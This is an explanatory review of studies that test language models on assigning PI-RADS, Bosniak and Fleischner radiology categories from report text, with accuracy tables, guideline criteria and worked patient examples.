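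If the scan had no contrast images, lesion 1 would stay in category 3 as well.

The category also depends on the PI-RADS version. Under version 2, whose tables appear in AdMeTech's *Section III*, a transition-zone lesion with a T2 score of 2 stayed in category 2 whatever its diffusion score. Version 2.1 raises it to category 3 if the diffusion score is 4 or 5. A model's training data probably includes both versions, and a prompt that just says "PI-RADS" doesn't specify which one to apply.

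### Two radiologists and four chatbots in Cambridge

Lee, Kessler and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the performance of ChatGPT and Bard/Gemini against radiologists*, used such a prompt, a case number followed by "PI-RADS?". They took the structured MRI reports of 100 consecutive men at a Cambridge hospital, none of whom had had a biopsy, and removed the clinical history, the conclusion and the PI-RADS category, which they used as the reference answer. They counted categories 1 and 2 as one because the difference between them has no clinical meaning.

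Two radiologists, one with 14 years' experience of prostate MRI and one with three, classified the same edited text. The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and Google's Bard in autumn 2023 and repeated the test a year later with GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap version of GPT-4o, and with Gemini 1.5, Bard's successor.

| Reader | Exact-match accuracy | Category 3 reports found (of 9) | Reports placed in category 3 |
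|---|---|---|---|
| Senior radiologist | 95% | 7 | 9 |
| Junior radiologist | 90% | 4 | 8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 83% | 6 | 11 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 79% | 6 | 14 |
| GPT-3.5 | 67% | 8 | 29 |
| Bard | 67% | 3 | 21 |

The numbers of category 3 reports found can be calculated from the published F1 scores, which combine the share of a category's cases that a reader finds with the share of the reader's answers in that category that are correct. GPT-3.5 found eight of the nine category 3 reports, but only by assigning 29 reports to that category.

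Nine of GPT-4o mini's 17 errors were category 5 reports that it placed in category 4. It seems to have had trouble with the size and extension rule, the simplest part of PI-RADS. These errors would rarely change whether a man has a biopsy. If categories 4 and 5 are merged, GPT-4o mini was right on 92 reports and the junior radiologist on 91. Gemini 1.5 made a more worrying mistake, lowering eight of the 39 reports in categories 4 and 5 to category 3.

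Neither newer model categorized reports consistently. Lee and colleagues compared each model's answer on the chat website with three more answers through its programming interface. GPT-4o mini gave the same category all four times for 76% of reports, and Gemini did so for 75%. The radiologists gave the same category both times for 92% and 94% of reports, but two readings are more likely to agree than four.

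These results are now mainly of historical interest. All four models are at least two generations old, and the prompt did not include the rules, a list of permitted categories or the PI-RADS version.

### Later tests on structured reports

Akdal Dolek and Besler (2026), in *Evaluation of large language models in assigning PI-RADS v2.1 categories*, gave four models 146 structured reports from a hospital in Ankara. They ran the models in December 2024, though the paper appeared in January 2026. The prompt named version 2.1 and the allowed scores, 1 to 5, but did not state the rules. Two radiologists agreed on the reference answers. Of the reports, 28 were category 3, three times as many as in the Cambridge sample.

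The table shows how often each model chose the right one of three groups.

| Model | Categories 1–2 (75 reports) | Category 3 (28 reports) | Categories 4–5 (43 reports) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-o1 | 93.3% | 75.0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 53.6% | 90.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 93.3% | 53.6% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Experimental Advanced | 81.3% | 57.1% | 88.4% |

GPT-o1 put 134 of the 146 reports (91.8%) in the right group, compared with 123 for GPT-4o. GPT-o1's reasoning mode may explain the difference, but the models also differ in other ways.

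The paper's F1 scores are less trustworthy than these accuracies. They range from 0.54 to 0.75 for category 3, and they are almost identical to the accuracies, which would be a strange coincidence. GPT-o1's F1 score of 1.00 for categories 4 and 5 would require that it never put a lower-category report in those categories, but the paper also gives a specificity of 84%, so it sometimes did.

The reports included each man's level of PSA, a protein in the blood that can rise with prostate cancer, and his PSA density, which is the level divided by the volume of the prostate. Neither is part of the PI-RADS score, but models tended to wrongly raise category 3 reports to 4 when PSA density was high. Gemini 2.0 also often raised category 1 and 2 reports to 3 when PSA was high and diffusion was moderately restricted. Akdal Dolek and Besler suggest telling the model to ignore PSA. Deleting both values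 from the report first would be safer.

A larger study found much closer agreement. *Zero-Shot PI-RADS Version 2.1 Scoring* tested ChatGPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 on 500 structured reports with the original scores hidden. Two abdominal radiologists scored the same reports, and a third settled their disagreements. The models agreed with the radiologists on 94.7% to 95.7% of reports, with a kappa of 0.89 to 0.91. ChatGPT-4 Turbo tended to give higher scores than the radiologists. Both models are older than GPT-o1, so the closer agreement is probably due more to differences in the reports and the scoring than to the models.

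### Free text is harder, for people as well

Results are weakest on free-text reports. *Evaluation of large language models for PI-RADS score extraction* (Wen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 239 such reports from one Chinese institution. GPT-4o chose the same category as an expert radiologist with over 20 years' experience in 56% of cases, and Gemini in 59%. The expert and a radiologist with five years' experience agreed on only 74%, so the reports evidently left considerable room for interpretation.

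The comparison may even favor the models, because the radiologists worked without the original score and other parts of the report, while the models received the raw text and an instruction to extract or infer a score. If some reports stated a category, the models could have copied it.

Both models did worse in the transition zone. On a chance-corrected scale similar to kappa, Gemini's agreement with the expert was 0.59 in the peripheral zone and 0.37 in the transition zone, and GPT-4o's was 0.50 and 0.37. The two more experienced radiologists also agreed less in the transition zone, at 0.56 compared with 0.79 in the peripheral zone.

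When the models were wrong, they usually scored too high. Of the 124 lesions the expert placed in category 2 or 3, GPT-4o placed 45 in category 4 or 5, and Gemini placed 44. Wen and colleagues attribute the errors on category 2 lesions to vague descriptions of the zone, which left the models unable to identify the dominant sequence. This is plausible, since no other part of the rules depends so heavily on a single word of the report.

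They attribute the results for category 3 lesions to missing or ambiguous contrast findings. But a peripheral zone lesion with a diffusion score of 3 stays in category 3 unless the contrast result is positive, and contrast doesn't affect the category in the transition zone. If the explanation is right, the models misapplied the rule by treating missing information as a reason to upgrade.

### Why category 3 is hard

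Category 3 means that the presence of clinically significant cancer is uncertain. In the transition zone, a T2 score of 3 covers lesions with mixed signal and blurred edges, plus anything that doesn't fit 2, 4 or 5, so a model has no single typical appearance to match against the report's wording.

A lesion can also be assigned to category 3 in several ways: an uncertain diffusion score in the peripheral zone without early enhancement, an uncertain T2 score in the transition zone, or a fairly harmless-looking T2 appearance in the transition zone with marked restriction on diffusion. In each case, a small misreading moves the lesion up or down a category, whereas a reader who slightly misjudges an obvious tumour will usually still put it in 4 or 5.

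Ambiguous wording in the reports makes this worse. Akdal Dolek and Besler found that models misread phrases such as "equivocal findings" and "borderline restriction". The models sometimes lowered the score when diffusion was equivocal and raised it when the PSA was high. A radiologist who writes "borderline" may mean a diffusion score of 3 or may be unsure between 2 and 3, and the text doesn't always show which.

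Radiologists have the same trouble. The junior reader in Cambridge found only four of the nine category 3 reports, fewer than either of the newer models, although with so few reports the difference could easily be chance. The abstract of *The evolving PI-RADS paradigm*, a review of the whole system (Ponsiglione, Schoots and Padhani, 2026), describes agreement between readers of the images as moderate, with significant discrepancies in the transition zone. When a model disagrees with the reference answer on a category 3 report, a second radiologist might have disagreed with that answer too.

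### Looking up a score or working it out

The difficulty of the task depends on how much of the scoring the radiologist has already done. If the report gives "PI-RADS 4", the model only has to copy it. If the report gives "peripheral zone, diffusion score 3, contrast positive", the model has to look up the category in a short table, which a few lines of ordinary software could do without error. If the report describes a "focal area, mildly dark on the ADC map, with early enhancement", the model first has to turn the description into a diffusion score, which requires some understanding of how radiologists write.

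Many reports make the task easy. The American College of Radiology's *PIRADS Report Template* (2019) gives a category for each lesion, repeats it in the impression and adds an overall category. The Cambridge and Ankara researchers removed the final category, which prevents models from copying it, but if a report still gives the score for each sequence, a model only has to look up the matching category. The Ankara reports described each sequence in detail, so the models tested on them probably had to interpret some of the findings themselves.

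Models are very good at copying information that a report already states. *Structured Transformation of Unstructured Prostate MRI Reports Using Large Language Models* (2025) tested five openly available models on 250 free-text Italian reports by seven radiologists in Milan. The models had to extract the prostate's dimensions and volume, the PSA density, and the location and PI-RADS score of each lesion. The reports clearly stated a score for all but five of the 366 lesions.

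The best model, a version of Llama 3.3 trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, averaged 98.6% across all these items. On lesion scores and locations together, the models scored between 95.7% and 97.3%. They did worse at counting the lesions, with 88.4% to 94.0% correct. Models sometimes missed a lesion, or counted one twice because the radiologist had mentioned it in two places. The models' average also varied with the radiologist who wrote the report, from 94.4% for one to 99.9% for another.

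In *Phenotyping prostate cancer in a national health system using large language models*, Dykstra and Tsao (2026) report a similar figure for American veterans: the correct PI-RADS score was extracted from 98.0% of MRI reports. Such figures are encouraging for anyone building a registry from reports that state a score.

GPT-5.2, the newest model in these studies, was correct on 90% of the most complex reports in the benchmark by Bose and colleagues, which included PI-RADS and two sets of liver scans. Copying may also have helped here, because the instructions for writing these synthetic reports asked for the key scores to appear in each report's impression.

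The extension criterion for PI-RADS category 5 depends only on whether the images show definite extension beyond the prostate. *Large Language Models for Detecting Extraprostatic Extension* (Goyal, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models could judge from free-text MRI reports whether cancer had spread beyond the prostate. The most accurate model, o3-mini, was right in 66.3% of cases. The reference answer was what pathologists found in the tissue, so a model could read a report perfectly and still be wrong because the spread was invisible on MRI. We therefore can't use this result to judge how well models apply the PI-RADS criterion.

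### Invented categories

Bard twice answered "PI-RADS 6", a category that doesn't exist. The original categories were 4 and 5, and both radiologists and the other three models got both right. Other models have produced nonexistent CAD-RADS categories, "6" and "4C".

A likely source is BI-RADS, the older and better-known breast-imaging system, which has a category 6, for biopsy-proven cancer, and a category 4C. A model that has seen far more BI-RADS reports than prostate reports could mix up the scales. No one has shown that this happened, but it would explain why models invent these labels rather than, say, "PI-RADS 9".

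Invented categories seem to be getting rarer. Gemini 1.5 and GPT-4o mini never produced one in Cambridge, and all four models in Ankara stayed between 1 and 5, as their prompt required. Software can reject such answers automatically, but it should then ask the model again or pass the report to a person. Both of Bard's invented answers were for men with a high probability of cancer, so a program that silently dropped invalid outputs would have missed two of the patients who most needed attention. Far more often, Bard chose a valid but wrong category, as when it put 16 of the 39 reports from categories 4 and 5 in category 3.

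### Errors across the biopsy threshold

Doctors use the PI-RADS category to help decide whether a man should have a biopsy, in which they take tissue from the prostate with a needle. Men in categories 1 and 2 can often avoid a biopsy, and doctors usually advise one for categories 4 and 5. In category 3, the decision depends more on other factors, such as PSA density. For screening, European experts recommend a biopsy at a modified PI-RADS score of 4 or more, according to the radiology news site AuntMinnie.

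An upgrade from 3 to 4 can therefore send a man for a biopsy he doesn't need, which risks bleeding and infection. The biopsy may also find a slow-growing cancer that would never have harmed him, and he may then be treated for it. A downgrade from 4 to 2 can leave an important cancer undiagnosed until it has grown.

Even a correct PI-RADS category doesn't reliably predict important cancer. A study of more than 3,400 men, covered in AuntMinnie's *PI-RADS falls short of prostate MRI expectations*, found important cancer in only 35% of those who scored 3 or higher, and in 49% of those who scored 4 or higher.

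Wen and colleagues had biopsy results for all 239 men, 85 of whom had important cancer, so their data show how many unnecessary biopsies the models' upgrades would have caused. The table shows the results if every man in category 4 or 5 were sent for biopsy.

| Reader | Biopsies | Important cancers found | Biopsies without important cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident (2 years) | 93 | 61 | 32 |
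| Fellow (5 years) | 102 | 74 | 28 |
| Expert (over 20 years) | 115 | 77 | 38 |
| GPT-4o | 147 | 77 | 70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 151 | 80 | 71 |

GPT-4o would have found as many important cancers as the expert, give or take one because its published counts omit a cancer, but with 32 more biopsies. Gemini would have found three more than the expert, with 36 more biopsies. Some doctors and patients might accept Gemini's tradeoff, but GPT-4o's seems hard to justify. Every man in the sample had actually had a targeted biopsy, so the MRI had usually shown a target. The rate of needless biopsies could be quite different in a wider group with more normal scans.

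The AUC, a common summary statistic, doesn't reveal this problem. It is the chance that a randomly chosen man with cancer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen man without it, with ties counting half. A model can rank patients well and still put too many of them above the threshold, because raising everyone's score doesn't change the ranking. GPT-4o's AUC was 0.85, close to the fellow's 0.86 and above the resident's 0.81. In the 500-report study, ChatGPT-4 Turbo matched the original reports' AUC of 0.79 even though it assigned higher scores than the radiologists did.

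Correctly applied upgrades have both drawbacks and benefits. The Radiological Society of North America's *Upgraded PI-RADS 3 Prostate Lesions* describes evidence that lesions raised to category 3 under version 2.1 are less likely to contain important cancer than other category 3 lesions, so the newer rule may cause some unnecessary biopsies. But a study of 716 patients, covered in AuntMinnie's *PI-RADS optimizes MRI-based diagnostics for prostate cancer detection*, supports using the upgrading rules to choose who has a biopsy, particularly when doctors also consider a patient's other risks.

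That combined approach is becoming more common. Ponsiglione and colleagues describe a forthcoming "PI-RADS Pathway 2026" that will combine MRI findings with PSA density and other clinical information. This trend makes the errors in Ankara more serious. If a model raises a man's category because his PSA density is high, and his doctor then weighs that category alongside his PSA density, the same blood test counts twice towards a biopsy.

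## Bosniak: kidney cysts classified by descriptive detail

A Bosniak class depends on small details, such as how many thin partitions cross a cyst, whether its wall is 2 mm or 4 mm thick, and whether a bump on the wall has sloping or sharp edges. Unlike PI-RADS, Bosniak has no intermediate scores, so a model has to work from the radiologist's description. If the description leaves out one detail, the class may be impossible to determine.

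### The five classes

A simple kidney cyst is a thin-walled sac of fluid. More complicated ones have internal partitions (septa), thickened walls or solid lumps. Radiologists also look for enhancement, because tissue with a blood supply takes up contrast dye and fluid does not. These features are the main CT criteria in *Bosniak Classification of Cystic Renal Masses, Version 2019*.

| Class | Main CT findings | Suggested next step |
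|---|---|---|
| I | Thin, smooth wall (up to 2 mm), plain fluid, no septa or calcification | None |
| II | Thin, smooth wall and 1–3 thin septa; calcification allowed | None |
| IIF | Smooth, enhancing wall or septum 3 mm thick, or at least 4 thin, smooth, enhancing septa | Scans at 6 and 12 months, then yearly up to 5 years |
| III | Enhancing wall or septum at least 4 mm thick, or an irregular one with protrusions of up to 3 mm that have obtuse margins | Consider referral to a urologist |
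| IV | Enhancing nodule, meaning a protrusion of at least 4 mm with obtuse margins or of any size with acute margins | Consider referral to a urologist |

If a mass has features of several classes, the highest one applies. Class II also includes five kinds of uniform mass without septa, and some of these depend on how the scan was done. A uniform mass measuring 25 Hounsfield units (the CT scale on which water is 0) belongs in class II if the measurement comes from portal venous phase images, taken after contrast injection. The same density on a scan without contrast doesn't qualify. Radiologists often describe the scan technique outside the findings section, so a model that receives only the findings may lack this information.

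Some masses fall outside the Bosniak system. A mass counts as a solid tumor if more than 25% of it is enhancing tissue. The classification also excludes cyst-like lesions caused by infection, inflammation or blood vessels, and it isn't intended for patients with a syndrome that predisposes them to kidney cancer. A model that must choose one of the five classes can't give the right answer in these cases.

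Surgeons traditionally removed most class III and IV masses, although about half of the class III masses were benign. According to the case report *Unanticipated papillary renal cell carcinoma in a complicated renal cyst*, the 2023 Canadian guideline instead recommends monitoring class III and IV masses of up to 2 cm, and describes either monitoring or surgery as reasonable for those of 2 to 4 cm. The size of the whole mass therefore affects treatment but not the class.

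### One more septum, or a sharper angle

If a CT report describes a cyst with a thin, smooth wall and three thin, smooth septa that enhance, the cyst is in class II and the patient needs no more scans. A fourth septum of the same kind would put it in class IIF, and the patient would have six scans over five years. Möller, Jenssen and colleagues (2023), in *CEUS Bosniak Classification*, recommend contrast-enhanced ultrasound instead of CT for these scans, because CT repeatedly exposes people whose cysts are mostly benign to radiation.

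A model can apply this rule only if the radiologist counted the septa. The 2019 version defines "few" as one to three and "many" as four or more, but a radiologist who writes "a few septa" may not be using that definition, and "several" isn't defined. The report also has to mention enhancement. Four thin septa that don't enhance would be class II on MRI, but the CT criteria don't cover them.

The boundary between classes III and IV can depend on an angle. Consider this invented description:

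> Right kidney: 2.5 cm cystic mass with a thin wall and a small enhancing nodule measuring 3 mm.

A protrusion has obtuse margins if it rises gradually from the wall and acute margins if it meets the wall at a sharp angle. This mass would be in class III with obtuse margins and class IV with acute margins, but the description doesn't mention the margins.

The safest output is "III or IV, margins not stated", with a request to check the images. The word "nodule" could support class IV, because under the 2019 definitions a 3 mm protrusion is a nodule only if its margins are acute. A radiologist who used the term strictly therefore meant that the margins were acute, but many people call any small lump a nodule. If the report said only "small nodule", without a size or any mention of enhancement, even "III or IV" would be too narrow.

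The table lists the same suggested next step for both classes, but patients may get different treatment. Möller and colleagues cite a survey in which 60.1% of Canadian urologists said they rarely or never offered monitoring for class IV masses, compared with 13.7% for class III.

### Why the version matters

The previous version, from 2005, mostly uses words where the 2019 version uses numbers. It allows a "few" hairline septa in class II and "multiple" in class IIF, but doesn't define the cutoff between them.

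Some cysts clearly belong in different classes under the 2005 and 2019 versions. A uniformly dense 4 cm cyst that lies entirely inside the kidney and doesn't enhance on a full kidney CT is class IIF under the 2005 version because it is larger than 3 cm. The 2019 version dropped the size limit, so the same cyst is class II and needs no follow-up. Thick, nodular calcification without measurable enhancement was also class IIF in 2005. Under the 2019 version it is compatible with class II, though radiologists should consider an MRI before assigning a class.

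Sebastià, Cabedo and colleagues (2025), in *Defining new radiological patterns to improve classification of Bosniak III and IV*, applied the 2005 and 2019 versions to 57 masses from one hospital in Barcelona. All were class III or IV under the 2005 version and had been diagnosed by surgery or biopsy. The 2019 version changed the label of 36 masses. Of the 43 in class IV, 24 were reclassified as solid tumors, which Bosniak does not cover, and 12 of the 14 in class III moved up to class IV. Nine of those 12 were benign.

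The upgrades are surprising, since the 2019 version was meant to move more masses into lower classes. It seems to do so in broader samples. In *Interrater Agreement of Bosniak Classification Version 2019 and Version 2005*, which covered 185 patients, radiologists generally chose lower classes with the 2019 version. Sebastià and colleagues included only masses already in the top two classes, and nearly all their patients had surgery, so their sample had little room for downgrades.

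The newer version also leads to different errors. Zhang, Dai and Li (2022), in *Diagnostic performance of the Bosniak classification, version 2019 for cystic renal masses*, pooled five studies that compared the two versions directly, counting classes III and IV as a positive result for cancer. The 2019 version correctly gave a negative result for 62% of benign masses, compared with 41% for the 2005 version, but detected 88% of cancers, compared with 94%.

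Both versions remain in use. The 2022 European guideline refers to the 2019 version, while the 2021 American guideline refers to the 2005 version. As with PI-RADS, the prompt therefore has to name the version, and so does the reference answer, especially if it comes from an old report. Otherwise, a model could correctly apply the 2019 rules to the 4 cm cyst and be marked wrong because the original radiologist used the 2005 rules.

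### A test on 100 synthetic descriptions

Hacıbey and Kaba (2025), in *Bosniak classification of renal cysts using large language models*, tested five chatbots on 100 synthetic descriptions that imitated the content of CT reports. They wrote 20 for each Bosniak class, using established radiological criteria.

GPT-4 was the most accurate, at 87% zero-shot and 99% few-shot. Copilot scored 81% to 86%, Gemini 55% to 69%, and the search chatbot Perplexity 43% to 69%. Google's NotebookLM, which answers from documents the user supplies, scored 87% with retrieval-augmented generation. Hacıbey and Kaba didn't test it without retrieval, so its score doesn't show how much the retrieved text helped.

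GPT-4 made 13 errors with a zero-shot prompt and one when the prompt included examples. The examples may have helped it recall the rules or shown which thresholds the researchers were using. The abstract doesn't name a Bosniak version, and if the zero-shot prompt didn't either, some of the 13 errors could have been correct under the other version.

The sample is also small. For a score of 87 out of 100, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 92%, so chance could explain GPT-4's zero-shot lead over Copilot, but not its larger leads over Gemini and Perplexity.

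Class IIF remained difficult across the models. This makes sense because a 1 mm difference can change the class: a septum is class II at 2 mm, IIF at 3 mm and III at 4 mm. A model could misclassify every IIF description and still score 80% overall if it got everything else right, even though patients with IIF cysts are the ones who get years of follow-up scans.

Radiologists find IIF difficult too. Möller and colleagues describe a study in which 18 residents and fellows used the 2019 version to classify masses from the images. Their kappa was 0.18 for class IIF, compared with 0.49 to 0.69 for class I and 0.45 to 0.51 for class IV. A synthetic description avoids this disagreement because its writer decides in advance how thick the septum is.

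Descriptions built from the criteria can test whether a model knows the thresholds and can apply them when it has all the facts. If a chatbot gets fewer than half of such descriptions right, there is little reason to try it on real reports. GPT-4's 99% is strong evidence that it could apply the rules with the help of examples, but little evidence of how it would handle a report that mentions "some septation" without saying whether it enhances.

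### Vague wording in real reports

In *Structured Reporting in the Characterization of Renal Cysts by Contrast-Enhanced Ultrasound (CEUS)*, two experienced urologists reviewed ultrasound reports for 50 patients with cystic kidney lesions. They could easily extract the information they needed from 82% of the free-text reports and from all of the reports written with a template. A model reading the other 18% of the free-text reports would have no more information than the urologists had.

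Software developers may be tempted to replace vague words in reports with numbers. *Multi-Granularity 3D Kidney Lesion Characterization from CT Volumes* (2026) describes a language model that extracted the type, size, density and enhancement of each lesion from real kidney reports. The researchers needed a size for every lesion, so they converted "small" to 0.8 cm and "large" to 3.0 cm, with clinicians' approval. This was reasonable for training a system that reads CT scans, but it could be dangerous for Bosniak classification. If a program converted "small nodule" to 8 mm, any enhancing nodule described as small would automatically be in class IV, and nobody reading the output would know that the radiologist had never measured it.

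When a second reviewer checked 100 of those reports, most disagreements were about borderline cysts, particularly ones relabelled from probable to definite cysts. The reviewer didn't change the sizes. Hedged language seems to have caused more disagreement than measurements.

Precise measurements don't always determine the class either. Möller and colleagues ask where a septum between 3 and 4 mm thick belongs, since class IIF stops at 3 mm and class III starts at 4 mm. A septum of 2.5 mm falls into a similar gap between II and IIF. The 2019 version also doesn't formally define measurable enhancement. In 2005, Bosniak considered a rise of at least 20 Hounsfield units on CT to be likely enhancement and a rise of 10 to 20 to be indeterminate. If a report gives only the densities before and after contrast, and they differ by 15 units, the model can't determine whether the septum enhances.

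The word describing the wall's shape may matter most. In the 185-patient study, whether readers saw the wall or septa as smooth, irregular or nodular was the only factor that predicted disagreement about the 2019 class. It explained 60% of the variation on CT and 72% on MRI. Sebastià and colleagues' two readers also disagreed mainly about irregular thickening versus obtuse nodules, and about exact thickness. A model that reads "nodular thickening" has to choose between classes III and IV based on a phrase that another radiologist might not have used for the same images.

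### Little evidence from real reports or newer models

There is much less evidence for Bosniak than for CAD-RADS or PI-RADS. Hacıbey and Kaba's appears to be the only published study that scored language models on assigning Bosniak classes from text. Its best model, GPT-4, is now several generations old. Newer models would probably do better on the same descriptions, but there is no comparable score for them, or for any model on real reports.

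In *Multimodal Prediction of Renal Tumor Malignancy From Radiology Reports*, openly available models extracted the characteristics of kidney abnormalities from real reports but did not assign Bosniak classes. The annotators who prepared the correct answers agreed almost perfectly on what the reports stated, with a kappa of 0.95 to 1.00. *ChatGPT-4 Prompt* tested GPT-4 on Bosniak classes, but from ultrasound images rather than text.

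*Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (Nowak, Laß and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest thing to a real-world trial. In July 2025, 22 radiologists and residents at University Hospital Bonn had access to DeepSeek-R1 for a week, with ready-made prompts for everyday tasks. One set of prompts covered Bosniak, CAD-RADS, PI-RADS and Fleischner. The Bosniak prompt specified the 2019 version, included its rules, and instructed the model to ask for any missing information before assigning a class.

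Ten participants used the guideline prompts, and none reported a critical error. Their median rating for output quality was 8.5 out of 10. This is encouraging, but the researchers didn't report results for each guideline, so it isn't clear how often participants used the Bosniak prompt. The researchers also relied on users to notice mistakes and had no reference answers to check the output against.

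The Bosniak prompt contained a mistake that users could easily have missed. It defined irregular thickening as protrusions of *at least* 3 mm with obtuse margins, whereas the published definition is *up to* 3 mm. Suppose a cyst has two thin septa, one of which has an enhancing 2 mm protrusion with obtuse margins. Under the published rule it is class III, and the suggested next step is referral to a urologist. A model that followed the prompt exactly could put it in class II, and the patient would get no follow-up.

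## Fleischner: follow-up advice for lung nodules

The Fleischner guideline produces follow-up advice instead of a category. For one patient, the correct output might be "CT at 6 to 12 months, then consider another at 18 to 24 months", and for another it might be that the guideline doesn't apply. The size thresholds are simpler than Bosniak's criteria, and a model can look up most answers in a short table. But the right answer also depends on the patient's age and medical and smoking history, which the findings section often leaves out.

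A lung nodule is a roughly round spot up to 3 cm across. *Navigating pulmonary nodules* (2026), a review for primary care doctors, estimates that about a quarter of chest CT scans show nodules and that about 5% of nodules are cancer. Most patients therefore gain only reassurance from repeat scans. The 2017 revision of the guideline tried to reduce needless scans. *Incidental pulmonary findings on CT in daily practice* (Masci, Giuliani and colleagues, 2025) explains that the revision aimed to avoid follow-up of nodules with less than a 1% chance of being cancer, and that it raised the minimum size for routine follow-up from 4 to 6 mm. The revised guideline, *Guidelines for management of incidental pulmonary nodules detected on CT images* (2017), also replaced precise follow-up times with ranges, according to its abstract.

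### Looking up the advice

The follow-up advice in the table depends on the type, number and size of the nodules and, for solid nodules, on the patient's risk of lung cancer. A solid nodule is dense throughout. A ground-glass nodule is a hazy patch, and a part-solid nodule has both hazy and dense areas. Radiologists call the last two types subsolid.

| Nodules | Size | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| One solid | Under 6 mm | Low risk: no routine follow-up. High risk: optional CT at 12 months |
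| One solid | 6–8 mm | CT at 6–12 months. Then, low risk: consider CT at 18–24 months. High risk: CT at 18–24 months |
| One solid | Over 8 mm | Consider CT at 3 months, PET/CT or a biopsy |
| Several solid | Under 6 mm | Low risk: no routine follow-up. High risk: optional CT at 12 months |
| Several solid | 6 mm or more | CT at 3–6 months. Then, low risk: consider CT at 18–24 months. High risk: CT at 18–24 months |
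| One ground-glass | Under 6 mm | No routine follow-up |
| One ground-glass | 6 mm or more | CT at 6–12 months to see if it is still there, then every 2 years until 5 years |
| One part-solid | Under 6 mm | No routine follow-up |
| One part-solid | 6 mm or more | CT at 3–6 months. If unchanged with a solid part under 6 mm, yearly CT for 5 years |
| Several subsolid | Under 6 mm | CT at 3–6 months. If stable, consider CT at 2 and 4 years |
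| Several subsolid | 6 mm or more | CT at 3–6 months, then manage according to the most suspicious nodule |

PET/CT is a scan that shows how actively tissue takes up sugar, which cancers often do quickly.

The size is the average of the long and short diameters, rounded to the nearest millimeter. A solid nodule measuring 10 × 6 mm counts as 8 mm, and the patient needs a CT at 6 to 12 months. A model that used only the long diameter would put the nodule in the top size band and might suggest a biopsy.

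Some reports give a nodule's volume as well as its diameter, and Masci and colleagues prefer volumes because they are more accurate. The guideline treats volumes of 100 and 250 mm³ as equivalent to diameters of 6 and 8 mm, but the match isn't exact. A spherical nodule 8 mm across has a volume of about 268 mm³, so it falls in the 6–8 mm band by diameter but in the top band by volume.

For part-solid nodules, the 6 mm threshold applies to both the whole nodule and its solid part. The size of the whole nodule determines whether the patient needs a first follow-up scan, and the size of the solid part affects what happens after that. *Navigating pulmonary nodules*, for example, assigns a 17 mm nodule with a 5 mm solid part to the pathway for solid parts under 6 mm. A model could easily apply the row for whole nodules under 6 mm instead and advise no follow-up. Under the 2017 table, this patient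 needs a CT at 3 to 6 months and, if nothing changes, yearly scans for five years.

Some nodules need no follow-up even if the table recommends it for their size. These include nodules with a clearly benign pattern of calcium, and smooth, oval or triangular ones beside a fissure (a fold between the lobes of the lung), which are usually lymph nodes. Masci and colleagues point out that the guideline doesn't make clear what to do when a new solid nodule under 6 mm appears in a low-risk patient.

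Cancer risk is the least precise input. It rises with smoking, older age, a family history of lung cancer, emphysema, lung scarring, and a nodule that has a spiky edge or is in the upper lobes. The guideline has no formula for combining these factors. According to *Fleischner Society Recommendations for Follow-Up of Lung Nodules*, a summary from the Society of Thoracic Surgeons, the clinician judges whether the patient's chance of developing lung cancer is below or above 5%. A findings section will usually mention emphysema or a spiky edge, but smoking and family history belong in the clinical history, which may omit them.

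### Patients the guideline excludes

The guideline does not cover four groups:

- People under 35, who rarely get lung cancer.
- People with known cancer, whose nodule could be a metastasis, meaning that the cancer has spread to the lung.
- People with a weakened immune system, whose nodule is more likely to be an infection.
- People having a lung cancer screening scan, for whom Lung-RADS applies.

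A model has to check these exclusions before it considers the nodule's size. If it doesn't, it may recommend a follow-up interval that fits the size but comes from the wrong guideline. A doctor reading the output could easily miss this error because the interval looks right.

The cancer exclusion is also worded inconsistently. The main text of Masci and colleagues' review excludes patients with a "recent history of malignancy", while a note to their table excludes those with a known primary cancer. *Navigating pulmonary nodules* excludes anyone with a history of malignancy. A woman successfully treated for breast cancer 20 years ago might be eligible under the first wording but is clearly ineligible under the third.

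### Options that turn into instructions

Fleischner advice is harder to score than a single CAD-RADS category such as 3 or 4A, because it can be too narrow, too firm or incomplete without being entirely wrong. If the guideline recommends a CT at 6 to 12 months and a model answers "CT at 6 months", a grader has to decide whether that counts as a match.

Even summaries written by specialists can change the advice. For a low-risk patient with a single solid nodule of 6 to 8 mm, the 2017 table lists a second follow-up scan only as something to consider. *Navigating pulmonary nodules* recommends that all patients with such a nodule have the second scan if the first shows no change. It also recommends a second scan for higher-risk nodules under 6 mm, for which the table lists only an optional scan at 12 months. These may be sensible clinical choices, but a model that learned the guideline from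 this review would give firmer advice than one that learned it from the original.

The prompt Nowak and colleagues used in the Bonn hospital trial makes a similar change. For a single solid nodule over 8 mm, the guideline lists a CT at 3 months, a PET/CT and a biopsy as options to consider. The prompt tells the model to recommend the CT and consider the other two. This could make a doctor less likely to go straight to a biopsy when a nodule looks very suspicious.

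### Three patients with the same nodule

Here is an invented description that could appear in three patients' reports.

> Single solid nodule in the right lower lobe, 7 mm average diameter, smooth margins. No other nodules. No emphysema.

The first patient is a 45-year-old man who had the scan after a car accident. He has never smoked, has no family history of lung cancer, and has no cancer or immune problem. The guideline applies, and the correct advice is to repeat the CT at 6 to 12 months, then consider another at 18 to 24 months. A good answer gives both steps and keeps the word "consider". It should also briefly say why he counts as low-risk, so that a doctor who knows of a risk factor, such as years of work with asbestos, can correct it.

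The second patient is a 62-year-old woman who was diagnosed with bowel cancer last year, so the guideline does not apply to her. A good answer should include this reason, refer the decision to her cancer team, and suggest comparing the scan with any earlier ones. It should not include the interval of 6 to 12 months, even as a fallback. Masci and colleagues note that most metastases grow within three months, so waiting up to a year could delay her treatment.

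The third patient's report gives chest pain as the reason for the scan, but no age, smoking history or other medical history. The missing age, cancer history and immune status matter much more than the missing risk factors, because any of them could make the guideline inapplicable. With a 7 mm nodule, low-risk and high-risk patients both need a CT at 6 to 12 months and differ only in whether the second scan is optional. A good answer would be: "If the patient is at least 35 and has no known cancer or immunosuppression, CT at 6–12 months. Then CT at 18–24 months if high-risk; consider it if low-risk."

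If the nodule measured 5 mm instead, the missing risk factors would affect the first step. A low-risk patient would need no routine follow-up, while a high-risk patient could have an optional CT at 12 months.

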